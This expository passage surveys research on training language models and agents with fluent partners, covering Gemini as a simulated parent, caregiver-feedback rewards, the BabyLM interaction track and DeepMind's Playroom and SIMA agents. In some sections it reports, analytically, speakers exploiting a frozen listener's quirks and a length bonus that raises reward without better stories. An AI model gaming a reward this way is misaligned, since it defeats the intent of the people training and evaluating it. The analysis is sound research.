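These learners could talk to the partner without limit, but they were trained only on whether each round succeeded. In a further experiment, the partner gave a limited number of examples, and the learner could store the partner's messages and imitate them. With 50 examples of shapes, an agent that had only listened to the partner scored 88.3% as a speaker. With 200 examples of concepts, it scored 81.2%, compared with 48.7% after unlimited conversation without imitation. Without imitation, a limited number of examples was not enough for the agent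 to learn even the role it had practised with the partner. But imitating a limited number of examples wasn't always better than unlimited conversation. An agent that had only spoken to the partner about concepts scored 77.8% as a listener with 200 examples, compared with 88.4% after unlimited conversation.

Gul and Artzi (2024) later tested the connection between understanding and speaking in models that learned from thousands of referential games with human users. Linking the two raised the models' performance by up to 26 percentage points over time and made their language much more like people's.

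### Large models and the order of training

Developers usually train large language models in a similar order. They first train the model to predict text, then to imitate good answers that people have written or selected, and then with rewards for its own answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the last two stages. According to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), doing these two in sequence is the dominant approach for reasoning models, and developers have reported that it works better than either stage alone.

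Some researchers disagree about the value of the imitation stage. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* cites Meta's warning that too much imitation can limit what a model later learns from reward, and another group's finding that models do better without the imitation stage. Some developers alternate between imitation and learning from reward, as Lowe and colleagues did. But a model that skips the imitation stage has still learned a language from a huge amount of text, so its success doesn't contradict the 2020 finding, which was about agents that try to earn rewards before they know any of the language.

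The reason that applies best to large models is the difficulty of inventing a language, since text prediction spares them the search for their first useful sentences. The argument about filling in unknown words hardly applies, because a model trained on much of the web has few common words left to learn. For the same reason, developers can't use counts such as 17 or 20 examples to estimate how much human data a large model needs. Lowe and colleagues note that they left out training on large collections of text and tasks that take more than one step.

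The results on drift are more relevant, though still indirect. They suggest that starting with human language isn't enough to preserve it, and that some imitation has to continue while the model learns from reward. But the small networks in these games were weak at English to begin with, and their reward depended on a partner understanding them, whereas a large model solving a mathematics problem may have no listener.

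Referential games with large models are a closer comparison, though practice serves a different purpose in them. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), the speakers are models trained on pictures and text, so they already know English when the game begins. Their partner is a model trained to estimate where a person would look while listening to a description. Besides the reward for a correct final choice, a speaker can earn more for words that guide the listener's eyes well during the search. This produced descriptions much better suited to the listener than rewarding the outcome alone. The human data records how people listen, and the speaker uses it to learn which true descriptions will help.

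## Child-sized language models with a fluent parent

A large language model can speak more freely than a scripted teacher and reply more often than a person. Since 2024, several groups have used one as the parent, teacher or judge of a much smaller model. Most of these small models first learn to predict text of roughly the kind and amount that a child hears. The two models share no physical world, so the large model can only offer its own sentences and judge those of the small one. Comparing a small model taught this way with one trained on text alone shows what the large model's help adds.

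Researchers check the result in two ways. A minimal-pair test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep", and measures how often the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%. BLiMP is the standard collection of such pairs, and Zorro is a version adapted to the speech that children hear. A generation test measures how many of the model's own sentences are grammatical. The two tests can give different results because a minimal pair may test a construction that the model never uses.

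### Summaries for a listener that answers questions

The caregiver's game can be played without a world by using text instead of photographs. In a 2025 experiment, a speaker summarised a text for a frozen listener and earned a reward when the summary let the listener correctly answer questions about the text.

Speakers that started with random parameters learned nothing from this. A single word was often enough in Zhu's game with photographs, but a jumble of words seldom helps anyone answer a question about a text. When speakers could already write, reward training made their summaries more useful to the listener but didn't improve their grammar.

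Adding a penalty for length produced telegraphic speech, in which a speaker keeps the content words and drops small grammatical ones, as toddlers do when they say "want milk". The listener knows enough English to fill in the missing words, so leaving them out can raise the average reward. Suppose a right answer adds 1 to the reward and each word subtracts 0.02. The ten-word sentence "The dog slept on the old sofa in the kitchen" lets the listener answer correctly 95% of the time, for an average of 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. "Dog slept sofa kitchen" lets it answer correctly only 90% of the time, but averages 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82.

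This result shows that penalizing speech can lead a model to leave words out, which is one of the best-known features of toddlers' language. Toddlers may do so for other reasons, such as not yet knowing the words or being unable to plan a longer sentence. The result also shows that pressure to be understood can make speech less grammatical when the listener is much more fluent than the speaker.

### A parent played by Gemini

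*Wanting to be Understood*, by Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025), comes closer to a conversation between parent and child. The child is a language model with 2.9 million parameters, tiny even for this research. It first learned to predict about 725,000 words that real parents had said to infants up to 12 months old. The words came from CHILDES, a large archive of recorded conversations between children and adults.

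The parent was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers wrote roughly 200 play scenes, such as a parent and child exploring a bin of fabric squares, water beads and plastic spoons. In each conversation, the parent and child took 25 turns. The researchers told Gemini the child's age, which rose from 12 to 36 months during training, and asked it to use a playful tone that encouraged the child to speak.

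After each reply from the child, Gemini received a second set of instructions, to act as a teacher watching the conversation and score how intelligible the reply was from 0 to 100. The researchers chose a teacher because a parent might have been too generous. A reply could score well without being grammatical, but repetition lowered the score. The score served as the child's reward in training with PPO, the relative of REINFORCE that Zhu and colleagues also used.

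The child became more intelligible by this measure. The fitted trend was 0.003 points per training round, or about 12 points for every 4,000 rounds, although scores varied so much from round to round that the trend accounted for only a tenth of the variation. The child's knowledge of words and grammar hardly moved:

| Test | After reading only | After talking with Gemini | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
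| Agreement between the model's word groupings and parts of speech | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Choosing the right form of a made-up word | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 5.5 of 11 |
| Agreement between the model's word groupings and categories of meaning | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Picking the odd one out of three words | 51.0% | 52.0% | 33.3% |

The made-up words come from a classic test for children, who see one "wug", then another, and are expected to say that there are two "wugs". Eleven items are too few to detect anything but a large change. The one-point gain at picking the odd word out of three, such as "banana" from "mommy, banana, baby", is probably one extra correct answer.

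The rise in intelligibility is hard to interpret because Gemini supplied both the reward and the final scores. A speaker can learn to exploit the quirks of a frozen listener, as some did in the experiments with Jenny and Mike. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that evaluation normally goes beyond the training reward, but argue that Gemini's judgement was the best measure available to them. They also had GPT-4 score 125 of the child's utterances. Its scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.57, so the two sets of scores shared about a third of their variation. That supports the scoring method in general, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4's scores would have risen by the same amount.

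Better evidence comes from recordings of real children, which played no part in the reward. Over training, the model's utterances became more similar to those of 20-month-olds, both when it talked with Gemini and when it responded to things real parents had said. The similarity rose steadily but only slightly, by about 0.06 per 5,000 rounds on one measure and 0.007 on another. Such measures usually have a maximum of 1. The researchers suggest that a learner with limited knowledge sounds like a child because it keeps things simple to make itself understood.

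The child was rewarded for communicating and had to answer Gemini's sentences, but it was never trained to predict or imitate them, so they influenced it less than one might expect. Imitation made the speaker fluent in the caregiver game with photographs, and the researchers propose adding it in future work. They also point out that children usually want to be understood in order to get something else, such as a drink of water. The simulated child had no such goal, because it could ask for water but never felt thirst or received a drink.

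### Four ways of answering a child

Real parents don't give scores from 0 to 100. They say "what?" or "that's right", or they carry on with the conversation. To find out whether such responses could teach grammar, Jing Liu, Marianne Schweitzer and Abdellah Fourtassi turned them into rewards in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, from September 2026. They compared four kinds:

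- **Communicative feedback:** the caregiver acknowledges what the child said ("okay", "yeah") or asks for clarification ("huh?").
- **Structural alignment:** the caregiver reuses the child's sentence structure, possibly with different words.
- **Semantic contingency:** the caregiver's reply stays close to what the child meant.
- **Affective feedback:** the caregiver responds warmly, as in "that's amazing!"

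Programs first labelled the caregivers' replies in CHILDES, with no live partner taking part. For structural alignment, a program replaced each word in the child's utterance and the caregiver's reply with its part of speech, then listed the neighbouring pairs. If a child says "you eat apple", the pairs are pronoun–verb and verb–noun. If the caregiver replies "I eat bananas too", the pairs are pronoun–verb, verb–noun and noun–adverb. The score is the number of shared pairs divided by the number of pairs in the longer list, which here is 2/3.

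For each kind of feedback, the researchers then trained a separate network to predict this score from the child's utterance alone, which amounts to estimating how caregivers typically respond to such utterances. They froze each network and used its estimate as the reward for a small language model already trained on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words of caregivers' speech. They repeated each experiment with 27 combinations of random numbers.

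The results at the smallest scale were too noisy to be useful. For the other two scales, the table shows how much each reward changed the percentage of the model's own sentences that were grammatical, according to a program built for children's conversations. The figures are adjusted for differences in sentence length and in the number of non-words.

| Behaviour that the reward is based on | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
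|---|---|---|
| Caregiver reuses the sentence structure | +7.7 points | +6.0 points |
| Caregiver doesn't ask for clarification | +5.0 points | +3.1 points |
| Caregiver acknowledges the utterance | +1.7 points | +1.7 points |
| Caregiver responds warmly | −3.8 points | −3.1 points |
| Caregiver's reply stays close in meaning | −9.2 points | −6.1 points |

The gains from acknowledgments could be due to chance. The result for clarification requests agrees with an earlier study by Mitja Nikolaus and Fourtassi, *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, which tested whether caregivers' feedback improves grammar beyond what a learner gets from hearing the language. In that study too, learning to avoid clarification requests made the model's sentences more grammatical.

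Structural alignment probably helps because caregivers are competent speakers, who are more likely to reuse part of a child's sentence if it was well formed. Reuse is therefore a sign of good grammar even when the caregiver isn't trying to teach. Rewarding closeness in meaning may have the opposite effect. When a child says "he a lion", a caregiver may well answer "yes, he's a lion", which corrects the error but keeps the meaning, so the child's ungrammatical sentence would be rewarded.

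The rewards based on warmth and closeness in meaning hurt grammar, but warmth led to longer utterances, and closeness in meaning led to more content words and a more varied vocabulary than the other rewards did. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi therefore think different responses may help with different parts of language.

None of the four rewards reliably improved scores on BLiMP or Zorro. Scores also didn't reliably improve in the earlier study on clarification requests or in the experiment with summaries. So rewards from caregivers can change a small model's output without any sign that the model has learned a general rule of grammar.

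### Learning to use English or learning its structure

Xu and colleagues take their results to mean that interaction matters more for the practical use of language than for its structure, which a learner can pick up by listening. This fits the results so far, in which models became easier to understand or made fewer mistakes in their own sentences, but scored no better on tests of structure than they had after learning by prediction alone.

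A model can make fewer mistakes without learning any grammar. Suppose it uses two sentence patterns equally often, and gets "that is a …" right 90% of the time and a more complicated pattern right 50% of the time. Its sentences are 70% grammatical. If reward leads it to use the easy pattern 70% of the time, this rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%, although it is no better at either pattern. A minimal-pair test wouldn't detect the change, because both sentences in a difficult pair become less probable together. Controlling for sentence length removes some of this effect, but short sentences also vary in difficulty. The model trained on structural alignment produced simple sentences such as "so that is a duck", "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey".

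But the rewards may also have been too weak to teach structure. Under Gemini's instructions, an intelligible reply didn't have to be well formed, and the listener in the summary game could answer questions from fragments. Such rewards give the learner little incentive to improve its grammar. Clarification requests are a better signal, but a noisy one. Suppose half the child's utterances are ungrammatical, and caregivers say "what?" after 15% of those and 10% of the grammatical ones. Hearing "what?" then raises the probability that the utterance was ungrammatical from 50% to 60%. The child still doesn't know which word was wrong, or whether the caregiver just didn't hear.

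The amount of training may also have mattered. Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth and updated the model after every five utterances. They chose these settings because the model could still predict real parents' speech well afterwards, a criterion that probably favoured settings that changed the model very little.

Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi point out that the BLiMP and Zorro tests concentrate on classic problems of grammar, which only partly overlap with the errors children make when they speak. Reward acts on the errors a model produces, so it could fix many of them without changing the test scores.

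To see whether reward could raise the scores, the researchers trained one more model with a reward that marked sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The model improved on both minimal-pair tests and in the sentences it produced. However, the network that gave the reward had been trained on the sentence pairs in those tests. The result shows that the small model can improve with this training method, but it doesn't show how good an ordinary partner's feedback would have to be.

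The weakness of the rewards seems enough to explain most of these failures, without assuming that interaction is inherently unable to teach structure. It is still plausible that interaction mainly teaches use, but a proper test would need a partner that gives more feedback than a number or an expression of confusion.

### Trials and demonstrations

A partner can also show the learner what a fluent speaker would have said. Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, combined such demonstrations with the learner's own attempts. Unlike the children in the other studies, their student started with random parameters and had a partner from the beginning. Out of every four training steps, it spent three predicting text and one with the teacher, as follows:

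1. The student receives the first five tokens of a real sentence and completes it. This is its trial.
2. The teacher receives the same five tokens and writes its own version, the demonstration. It has the same design as the student but has already trained for 100,000 steps.
3. A third model scores both versions.
4. PPO updates the student using both, so it learns from the teacher's sentence as well as its own.

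The score depends on how advanced the student should be by now. The researchers saved over 100 copies of the teacher at different points in its own training and collected about 2.5 million pieces of text from them. They then trained a larger model, LLaMA-2-7B, to estimate the step at which a given text would typically appear. The reward is

r = ln(n̂ / n)

where n̂ is the estimated step and n is the student's actual step. A student that at step 500 writes like a typical model at step 5,000 earns ln 10, or about 2.3. If it still wrote like that at step 50,000, it would earn −2.3. The researchers compare this to parents who celebrate a child's first words but worry if the child never gets beyond them.

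They measured how quickly the student learned each of 309 common words. A word's surprisal is the usual −log p penalty, here with base-2 logarithms, averaged over the places where the word occurs in real text. It starts high and falls as the model learns, and the "age of acquisition" is the step at which it has fallen halfway. The researchers report ages as base-10 logarithms, so a score of 2.94 means 10^2.94, or about 870 steps. The stricter measure averages the ages for thresholds from 50% to 95% of the way. These are the results for a collection of child-scale text:

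| Training | Halfway score | In steps | Stricter score | In steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text only | 2.94 | 870 | 3.18 | 1,510 |
| With the student's trials only | 2.90 | 790 | 3.20 | 1,580 |
| With the teacher's demonstrations only | 2.60 | 400 | 3.15 | 1,410 |
| With both | 2.10 | 126 | 2.95 | 890 |

With both trials and demonstrations, the student got halfway in about a seventh as many steps. On the stricter measure the advantage shrank to a factor of 1.7, and by the 95% threshold it was gone. The finished students also scored about the same on tests of language understanding (67.5 with the teacher and 67.2 without), so the teacher sped up early learning but didn't take the student further than reading did.

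The trials helped little on their own, but they helped a lot when combined with demonstrations. Ma and colleagues found that the student's progress on verbs and grammatical words was closely related to how often it had used them in its own trials. The relationship was weaker for nouns, which the researchers think a learner has to connect with the world outside language.

Another experiment shows that the student learned from the particular words in the demonstrations. The researchers stopped the teacher from using 40 chosen words. A student with an ordinary teacher got halfway to learning these words after about 220 steps, compared with 1,020 steps for a student that only predicted text. A student with the restricted teacher needed about 1,380 steps, more than the student with no teacher.

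### The cost of the teacher

The saving in steps doesn't account for the teacher's own 100,000 steps. This is reasonable for a child, whose parents have already learned to talk, but training the teacher adds to the cost for anyone who wants to train a model cheaply.

Even without that, the teacher may not save any computing time. According to Ma and colleagues, training the teacher took 20 hours on four graphics processors, or about 2.9 processor-seconds per step of ordinary prediction. Training a student for 10,000 steps took 36 hours on two processors, or about 26 processor-seconds per step, because it included generating and scoring sentences. Reaching the halfway point therefore took roughly 42 processor-minutes with prediction alone (870 × 2.9 seconds) and 55 with the teacher (126 × 26 seconds). The model that scored the sentences also had to be trained, on eight processors, and it had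 already been trained on far more text than any child will ever hear.

The teacher isn't much of a partner in this design either. It sees the same five tokens as the student but not the student's attempt, so it can't correct a particular mistake. In preliminary tests, the researchers replaced its demonstrations with the original sentences from the training text and noticed no difference. They preferred a model because it let them control the teacher's choice of words. The benefit therefore seems to come from comparing the student's attempts with good sentences, which a fixed set of reference sentences could provide.

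In a second control, the student learned to predict both its own trials and the teacher's demonstrations, without scores. It learned words at almost the same rate as a student that predicted ordinary text, so the scores mattered, at least early on. One reason may be that the teacher's sentences always look advanced for the student's age. A sentence typical of step 100,000 earns a reward of about 6.9 at step 100 and still 2.3 at step 10,000, so from early on the rewards strongly favour fluent sentences over the student's own.

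In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the teacher does respond to what the learner wrote. The learner had been trained on 100 million words and could produce mostly grammatical sentences, but it was very poor at conversation. Asked what it liked to do in summer, it replied "What's the matter?" and then argued with itself. The learner continued a dialogue, and a large model rewrote its reply to be more coherent and less repetitive. The learner was then trained to prefer the rewritten reply to its own.

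This made its replies more grammatical and better connected with each other. Adapting the teacher's language to the learner's level, as parents are supposed to do, added little. Salhan and colleagues also tried learners that had read less than 100 million words. These learners did well on the usual grammar tests, but they often repeated themselves or lost track of the conversation, and reward didn't improve them consistently. So a learner may need quite a lot of language before it can benefit from a conversation, as the speakers in the summary game did.

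### An open contest

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual contest to train language models on about as many words as a person hears while growing up. In 2025 it added an interaction track, in which the learner could have another language model as its partner. The track was a useful test because entrants could choose almost any kind of feedback.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules. The partner had to be one of three Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, or any model with fewer than 1 billion. It could talk, score or correct, but the learner couldn't have access to its parameters or word probabilities. This ruled out the common shortcut of training a small model to copy a large one's probabilities. The learner could receive at most 100 million words, including those from its partner, and could write at most 100 million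 of its own.

The organisers supplied a baseline for entrants to beat. Their call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), had announced two, one of them with a communicative reward, but the findings present only the one that learned from corrections. In each of 20 rounds, the learner read the first half of a passage and wrote a continuation. A Llama model revised this for grammar, coherence and relevance. The learner then trained to predict the revised passage, and after that to prefer the revision to its own version, using a method called SimPO. The penalty for each pair is

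−ln σ(β · (a_teacher − a_student) − γ)

where a_teacher is the average log-probability per token that the learner gives to the teacher's version, a_student is the same for its own, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The organisers set β to 2 and γ to 1. Suppose the learner starts out with averages of −3 for the teacher's version and −2 for its own. The penalty is about 3.05. If training reverses the two averages, it falls to 0.31. The γ means that the learner has to prefer the teacher's version by a clear margin.

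Four teams entered ten models. The winner beat the baseline by 0.3 points:

| Model | Likeness to people | Language tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 trained on text only | 17.1 | 55.4 | 36.2 |
| Interaction baseline | 20.4 | 54.1 | 37.3 |
| Interaction winner | 20.8 | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Best text-only baseline, with a different design | 24.2 | 62.7 | 43.5 |

The first three models have the same basic design. Those that had a partner scored slightly lower on language tasks, such as BLiMP and question answering, and higher on measures of likeness to people, such as predicting how long people take to read a word. Redesigning the network and its prediction task helped much more than adding a partner. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that learning from a partner is not yet as effective as training on natural text, but they want to keep exploring it.

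The winning entry, described by Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, taught a model to tell stories. The learner first trained on 900 million words, made up of ten passes through 90 million. It then wrote 331,200 stories, all from the same opening about a faraway land. A frozen Llama model gave each story 0 to 3 points for readability, for coherence and for creativity. The reward, leaving aside a penalty for departing from the original model, was

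R = (S/9 + 0.4 · L/100) / 1.4

where S is the total score and L is the story's length, up to 100 tokens.

The length part of the reward was meant to encourage longer stories, but it also let a model earn more reward without improving its score from the teacher. A 100-token story that scores no points earns 0.29, about the same as a 20-token story that scores 3. The researchers also started reward training from models that had been trained on less text. With a model trained on only 20 million words, the stories got longer but still scored close to zero. Models began to benefit from the teacher's scores somewhere between 20 and 50 million words.

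After reward training, a model that had read 90 million words wrote stories that scored higher than those of a model that had read 500 million words and had no teacher. Mayer Martins and colleagues say that 1 million words of interaction were worth 410 million words of reading. The 1 million words include only those the learner received. It also wrote about 20 million words and received a score for every story. This training took 20 processor-hours, compared with under 10 for reading 900 million words. The stories were still poor, averaging 2.3 out of 9. As with Gemini, the model that gave the rewards was also the judge. The researchers checked its scores against their own impressions while designing the instructions, and they recommend a proper comparison with human ratings.

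Most of the challenge's standard tests, which were independent of the teacher, showed no change. Grammar stayed about the same, as did the teacher's scores for readability, while its scores for coherence and creativity clearly rose. The exception among the standard tests was one that involves tracking what is in which box after a series of moves. The score rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, where guessing among the five answers would give 20%. The model was not directly rewarded for this skill, but writing a coherent story requires remembering where people and things are. If the gain holds up in repeated runs, it is the clearest sign in these studies that a partner's judgement can teach a small model something about using language that carries over to a different task.

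*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists two English tracks and a new multilingual track with English, Dutch and Chinese for the fourth challenge, in 2026. It lists no interaction track.

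## People as the fluent partners in a simulated playroom

Gauthier and Mordatch expected people to be extremely effective partners for training an agent. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested this on a large scale. They paid people to play together in a simulated house, recorded several years of play in total, trained agents on the recordings, and had people play with the agents and judge them.

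### Setters and solvers

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020), in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, put two players in the Playroom, an L-shaped room with furniture and toys such as rubber ducks and helicopters. The layout, objects and colours change with every game, and the corner hides part of the room from view. Each player controls a robot that can move around and pick things up, and the players can type messages to each other. A game goes like this:

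1. One player, the setter, sees a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", sometimes with a hint to refer to objects by colour.
2. The setter looks around and turns the prompt into a particular request or question.
3. The other player, the solver, carries out the request or types an answer.
4. The setter ends the game after a success or an obvious failure. Otherwise it stops after two minutes.

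The players were contractors paid by the hour, who swapped roles every half hour and partners every hour. They played 610,608 games, in which the setters typed 320,144 different messages. Games averaged 55 seconds, for a total of about 9,300 hours. Counting both players, that is about 18,600 hours, or roughly two years. DeepMind paid for about 40 times the 470 hours that a person might have needed to teach one simple BabyAI task.

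The agent would later take the solver's place, with a person as its fluent partner. This setup meets only some of the conditions of the 2016 proposal. The setter can't do anything that the solver can't, and the solver has no goal until the setter gives it one, as in BabyAI.

### Copying people, then practising

Abramson and colleagues would have preferred to train the agent while it interacted with people, but considered this impractical. If an untrained agent succeeded once in 1,000 tries, at half a minute each, a person would have to watch for about eight hours to see one success. They therefore began by training one network to imitate both roles in the recordings.

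Two extra training tasks helped the network connect words with images. In one, it predicted whether a picture and an instruction came from the same game. In the other, it predicted which coloured objects were in view, and the simulator supplied the correct answers.

Pure imitation has a well-known weakness. A solver that walks past the duck by mistake may end up facing a wall, a view that human solvers seldom had, so the recordings offer little guidance on what to do next. One mistake can then lead to another. To counter this, the researchers added a learned reward. A second network, the discriminator, received short clips of what a solver saw and read, and estimated the probability D that the solver was human. The agent's reward was

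r = −ln(1 − D)

which is about 0.11 when D is 0.1 and 2.3 when D is 0.9. Nobody programmed the discriminator to check whether the solver had done the task, but it seems to have learned something similar. When an agent put a white robot on a bed as instructed, the reward rose as it found the robot and put it down. When the researchers changed the robot's colour in the instruction and used the same clip, the discriminator gave little reward.

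The agent also needed someone to set it tasks while it practised, so one copy of the agent played the setter and another played the solver. For the best version, half the practice games instead replayed everything a human setter had done and typed in a recorded game. Language drift was probably a small risk, because a private code would have gained these agents little. Only the solver was rewarded, and the reward was for resembling a person. Both roles also kept imitating the recordings.

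### How people rated the agents

People watched thousands of games in which an agent responded to a replayed human setter, and decided whether it had succeeded:

| Training | Success as solver |
|---|---|
| Imitation, but without sight or without language | under 5% |
| Imitation only | 20% |
| Imitation and the extra lessons | 37% |
| The same, plus practice with an agent as setter | 47% |
| The same, plus practice with replayed human setters | 57% |
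| People | over 90% |

When the best agent played with live setters, it succeeded 59% of the time. The small improvement may be because a live setter can step out of the solver's way.

The discriminator's reward could not replace imitation. In a simpler task, putting a named object on a bed, an agent trained with this reward but without imitation never improved on its random starting behaviour. The Baidu learners trained by reward alone had failed in much the same way.

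Agents that practised did better at the tasks than pure imitators, but were worse at predicting people's actions in new recordings. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), from the same DeepMind team, suggests this is because a prediction score counts every moment equally, including the many when a player does nothing, while success may depend on a single grab at the right time.

Abramson and colleagues trained agents on a sixteenth of the recordings, then an eighth, and so on up to the full set. Each doubling raised scores on scripted tests by about the same amount. If this trend continued, the next such gain would take another two years of play, and the one after that another four.

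Practice with one kind of request also helped with others. An agent trained on an eighth of the games about placing objects and all the other games performed 60% as well as one trained on the full data, while an agent trained on that eighth alone performed 7% as well. In another test, the researchers removed all 23,000 games with an orange duck in the room from the training data. When asked to lift an orange duck, the resulting agent did almost as well as one trained with those games, so it had learned to combine "orange" with "duck".

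The following year, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) moved the games to a house with several rooms and used 2.94 years of five-minute recordings. The team dropped the discriminator and the simulator's answers, and kept only imitation and the training in matching pictures with instructions. The agent succeeded in over 70% of live interactions, about 75% of the rate for people. The tests in the two years differed, so the rise from 59% isn't an exact measure of progress. Part of the rise came from a better network, which beat the earlier imitator by 20% on average in scripted tests when both were trained on the 2020 recordings.

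This agent could not use nouns or verbs that were missing from its recordings, but it could learn new ones from fairly little additional human play. It learned to lift a drum and name its colour from less than 12 hours of play, and to "clear" a table or shelf from about one hour. These figures exclude the original recordings, so they measure only the play needed to add a word to a language the agent already has.

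### A reward made from human judgements

By then, the agent succeeded often enough for people's judgments to be informative. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), people set tasks for the imitation-trained agent, and raters marked moments of progress and setbacks in recordings. If the task was to put a tissue roll in the bath, picking up the roll counted as progress and dropping it on the floor as a setback. The raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 recordings, including some of games between people.

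A network then learned to estimate U_t, a number for how well the game was going at time t. When a rater had marked progress between times t and t′, the training penalty was

−ln σ(U_t′ − U_t)

Here σ is the same function as in the SimPO penalty. The network learned to give the later moment a higher number or, for a setback, to give the earlier moment a higher number. Because both moments come from the same game, nobody has to decide whether a good answer about a duck is better than a well-built tower.

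The agent's reward at each step was the change in U. Suppose U is 0 when the setter asks for the roll to go in the bath, 1 when the agent picks it up, and 3 when it is in the bath. The agent earns 1 for picking up the roll and 2 for putting it in the bath. If dropping the roll brings U back to 0, the agent loses the 1 it earned, so it gains essentially nothing by repeatedly picking the roll up and dropping it.

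The agent trained on this reward with replayed human setters while still imitating the recordings. In live play it succeeded 89% of the time, about 92 or 93% of the human rate. It also finished tasks faster than the agent trained by imitation alone. On a set of difficult recorded situations, it did better than an imitator with more than twice as many parameters. The gains were larger for moving things than for answering questions.

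The live results are better evidence than those from the experiment with Gemini as the parent, because people, not the network that supplied the reward, judged whether the agent succeeded.

The researchers also repeated the whole cycle for one kind of task, building towers. They collected 55,000 games with the imitator, trained a new agent on people's judgements of them, then collected 66,000 more with that agent and trained again. Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent scored higher than people did.

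### What people add to a script

An agent trained on scripted rewards for six tasks did well on those tasks but struggled when it interacted with people. People's requests are much more varied than templates, and often less exact. In one recorded game, the setter asked the solver to lift "the object next to the magenta table", probably meaning a red aeroplane on the floor. The solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also near the table, and the game counted as a success. A script with the aeroplane as the target would have marked this as a failure.

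Scripts can also misjudge answers, for example by rejecting "cyan" or "sky blue" for a toy when the expected answer is "blue". The 2021 team found that correcting the scoring of its counting test could change an agent's score by up to 30%. A scripted reward would train an agent to fit such mistakes, while a human judge can accept an answer nobody anticipated.

A person can also respond to what the agent says, but most of this training didn't use those responses. If the setter says "Put the ball in the box" and there are two balls, the agent might ask which one. Raters were told to count such a question as progress. But a replayed setter can't answer, because its words come from an old game, so an agent could learn that asking is good without learning to use the reply.

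The 2022 team tried to solve this by training solvers with a frozen partner, a setter that had learned to imitate people. In live play, these solvers did as well as those trained with replayed setters, but they did worse on the difficult recorded situations. The researchers note that a useful artificial setter has to give instructions that are coherent, varied, and possible to carry out.

### The cost of human partners

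Even testing an agent with people is slow. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports an average of about 2,200 five-minute sessions per agent, or 183 hours. The team tested over 500 agents, and doing so through live play would have taken around 92,000 hours.

They developed a test that uses recordings and takes less than a sixth of the human time that live play does. The start of a recorded game is replayed to the agent, which takes over at a chosen point, such as just after an instruction. People watch what it does next and mark success or failure. The test's ranking of agents matched the ranking from live play fairly well, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for scripted tests and 0.46 for predicting people's actions.

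Another drawback of training on people's judgements is that they go out of date. A reward network is reliable only for behaviour similar to what the raters saw. Once training has changed the agent, it may do things they never judged, and people have to rate it again. The tower experiment needed a second large set of games for this reason, although it covered only one kind of task.

So these experiments only partly confirm what Gauthier and Mordatch expected. People were very effective as a source of examples and judgements, but the agents did not learn while talking with them. The researchers had to record human play first and train the agents on it afterwards.

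### Partners who adjust to the learner

A person's behaviour may change while the learner trains, unlike that of a script or a frozen network. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that people tended to give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, and that people's behaviour drifted as the agents' performance changed.

People can make a weak agent look better than it is by giving it easier tasks. Suppose a weak agent succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, while a strong agent succeeds at 90% and 60%. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, they score 60% and 75%. If people notice the weak agent's trouble and make 80% of its tasks easy, it scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 72%, only 3 points below the strong agent. The test with recordings avoids this by giving every agent the same situations.

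The adjustment would also complicate live training, because the learner's problem would no longer be stationary in practice. A person who remembers last week's failures might still follow a fixed rule, but that rule would depend on every earlier session, and the agent has no record of most of them. From the agent's point of view, requests in the same room would become harder from one month to the next.

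This is a much milder problem than language drift, because people reportedly changed which tasks they set, and the easier requests were still in English. People who speak English all day outside the playroom are also unlikely to start calling a duck a ball because one agent does. They are roughly fixed partners in the sense that their language stays stable while their requests change. Easier requests might help a beginner, as they are supposed to help children, but the playroom studies didn't test this. Agents that learn from recordings can't benefit from this kind of adjustment, because the setters in the recordings were adjusting to other people.

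### From the playroom to video games

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to commercial video games. Its agent, SIMA, sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. It learned by imitating people recorded in over ten environments, including the house from the earlier experiments and games in which players mine for gold or fly between planets. In some recordings, a setter again worked with a solver. In others, one person played freely and added descriptions afterwards.

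The paired recordings show more clearly how words lead to actions, because the instruction comes first. A description added later may not match what the player was trying to do. But pairing takes two people's time, and checking the results can take more. When no program could tell whether SIMA had succeeded, typically five experienced players rated each video, which Abi Raad and colleagues call their slowest and most expensive test.

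Its successor, described in *SIMA 2* (DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025), is a Gemini model trained on human gameplay and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for completing tasks that a program could check. In the environments it had trained in, it succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and nearly as often as experienced players, though it was still clearly behind them at combat and gathering resources. The comparison with the first SIMA doesn't isolate the value of human partners, since the new agent also had Gemini's knowledge and reinforcement learning.

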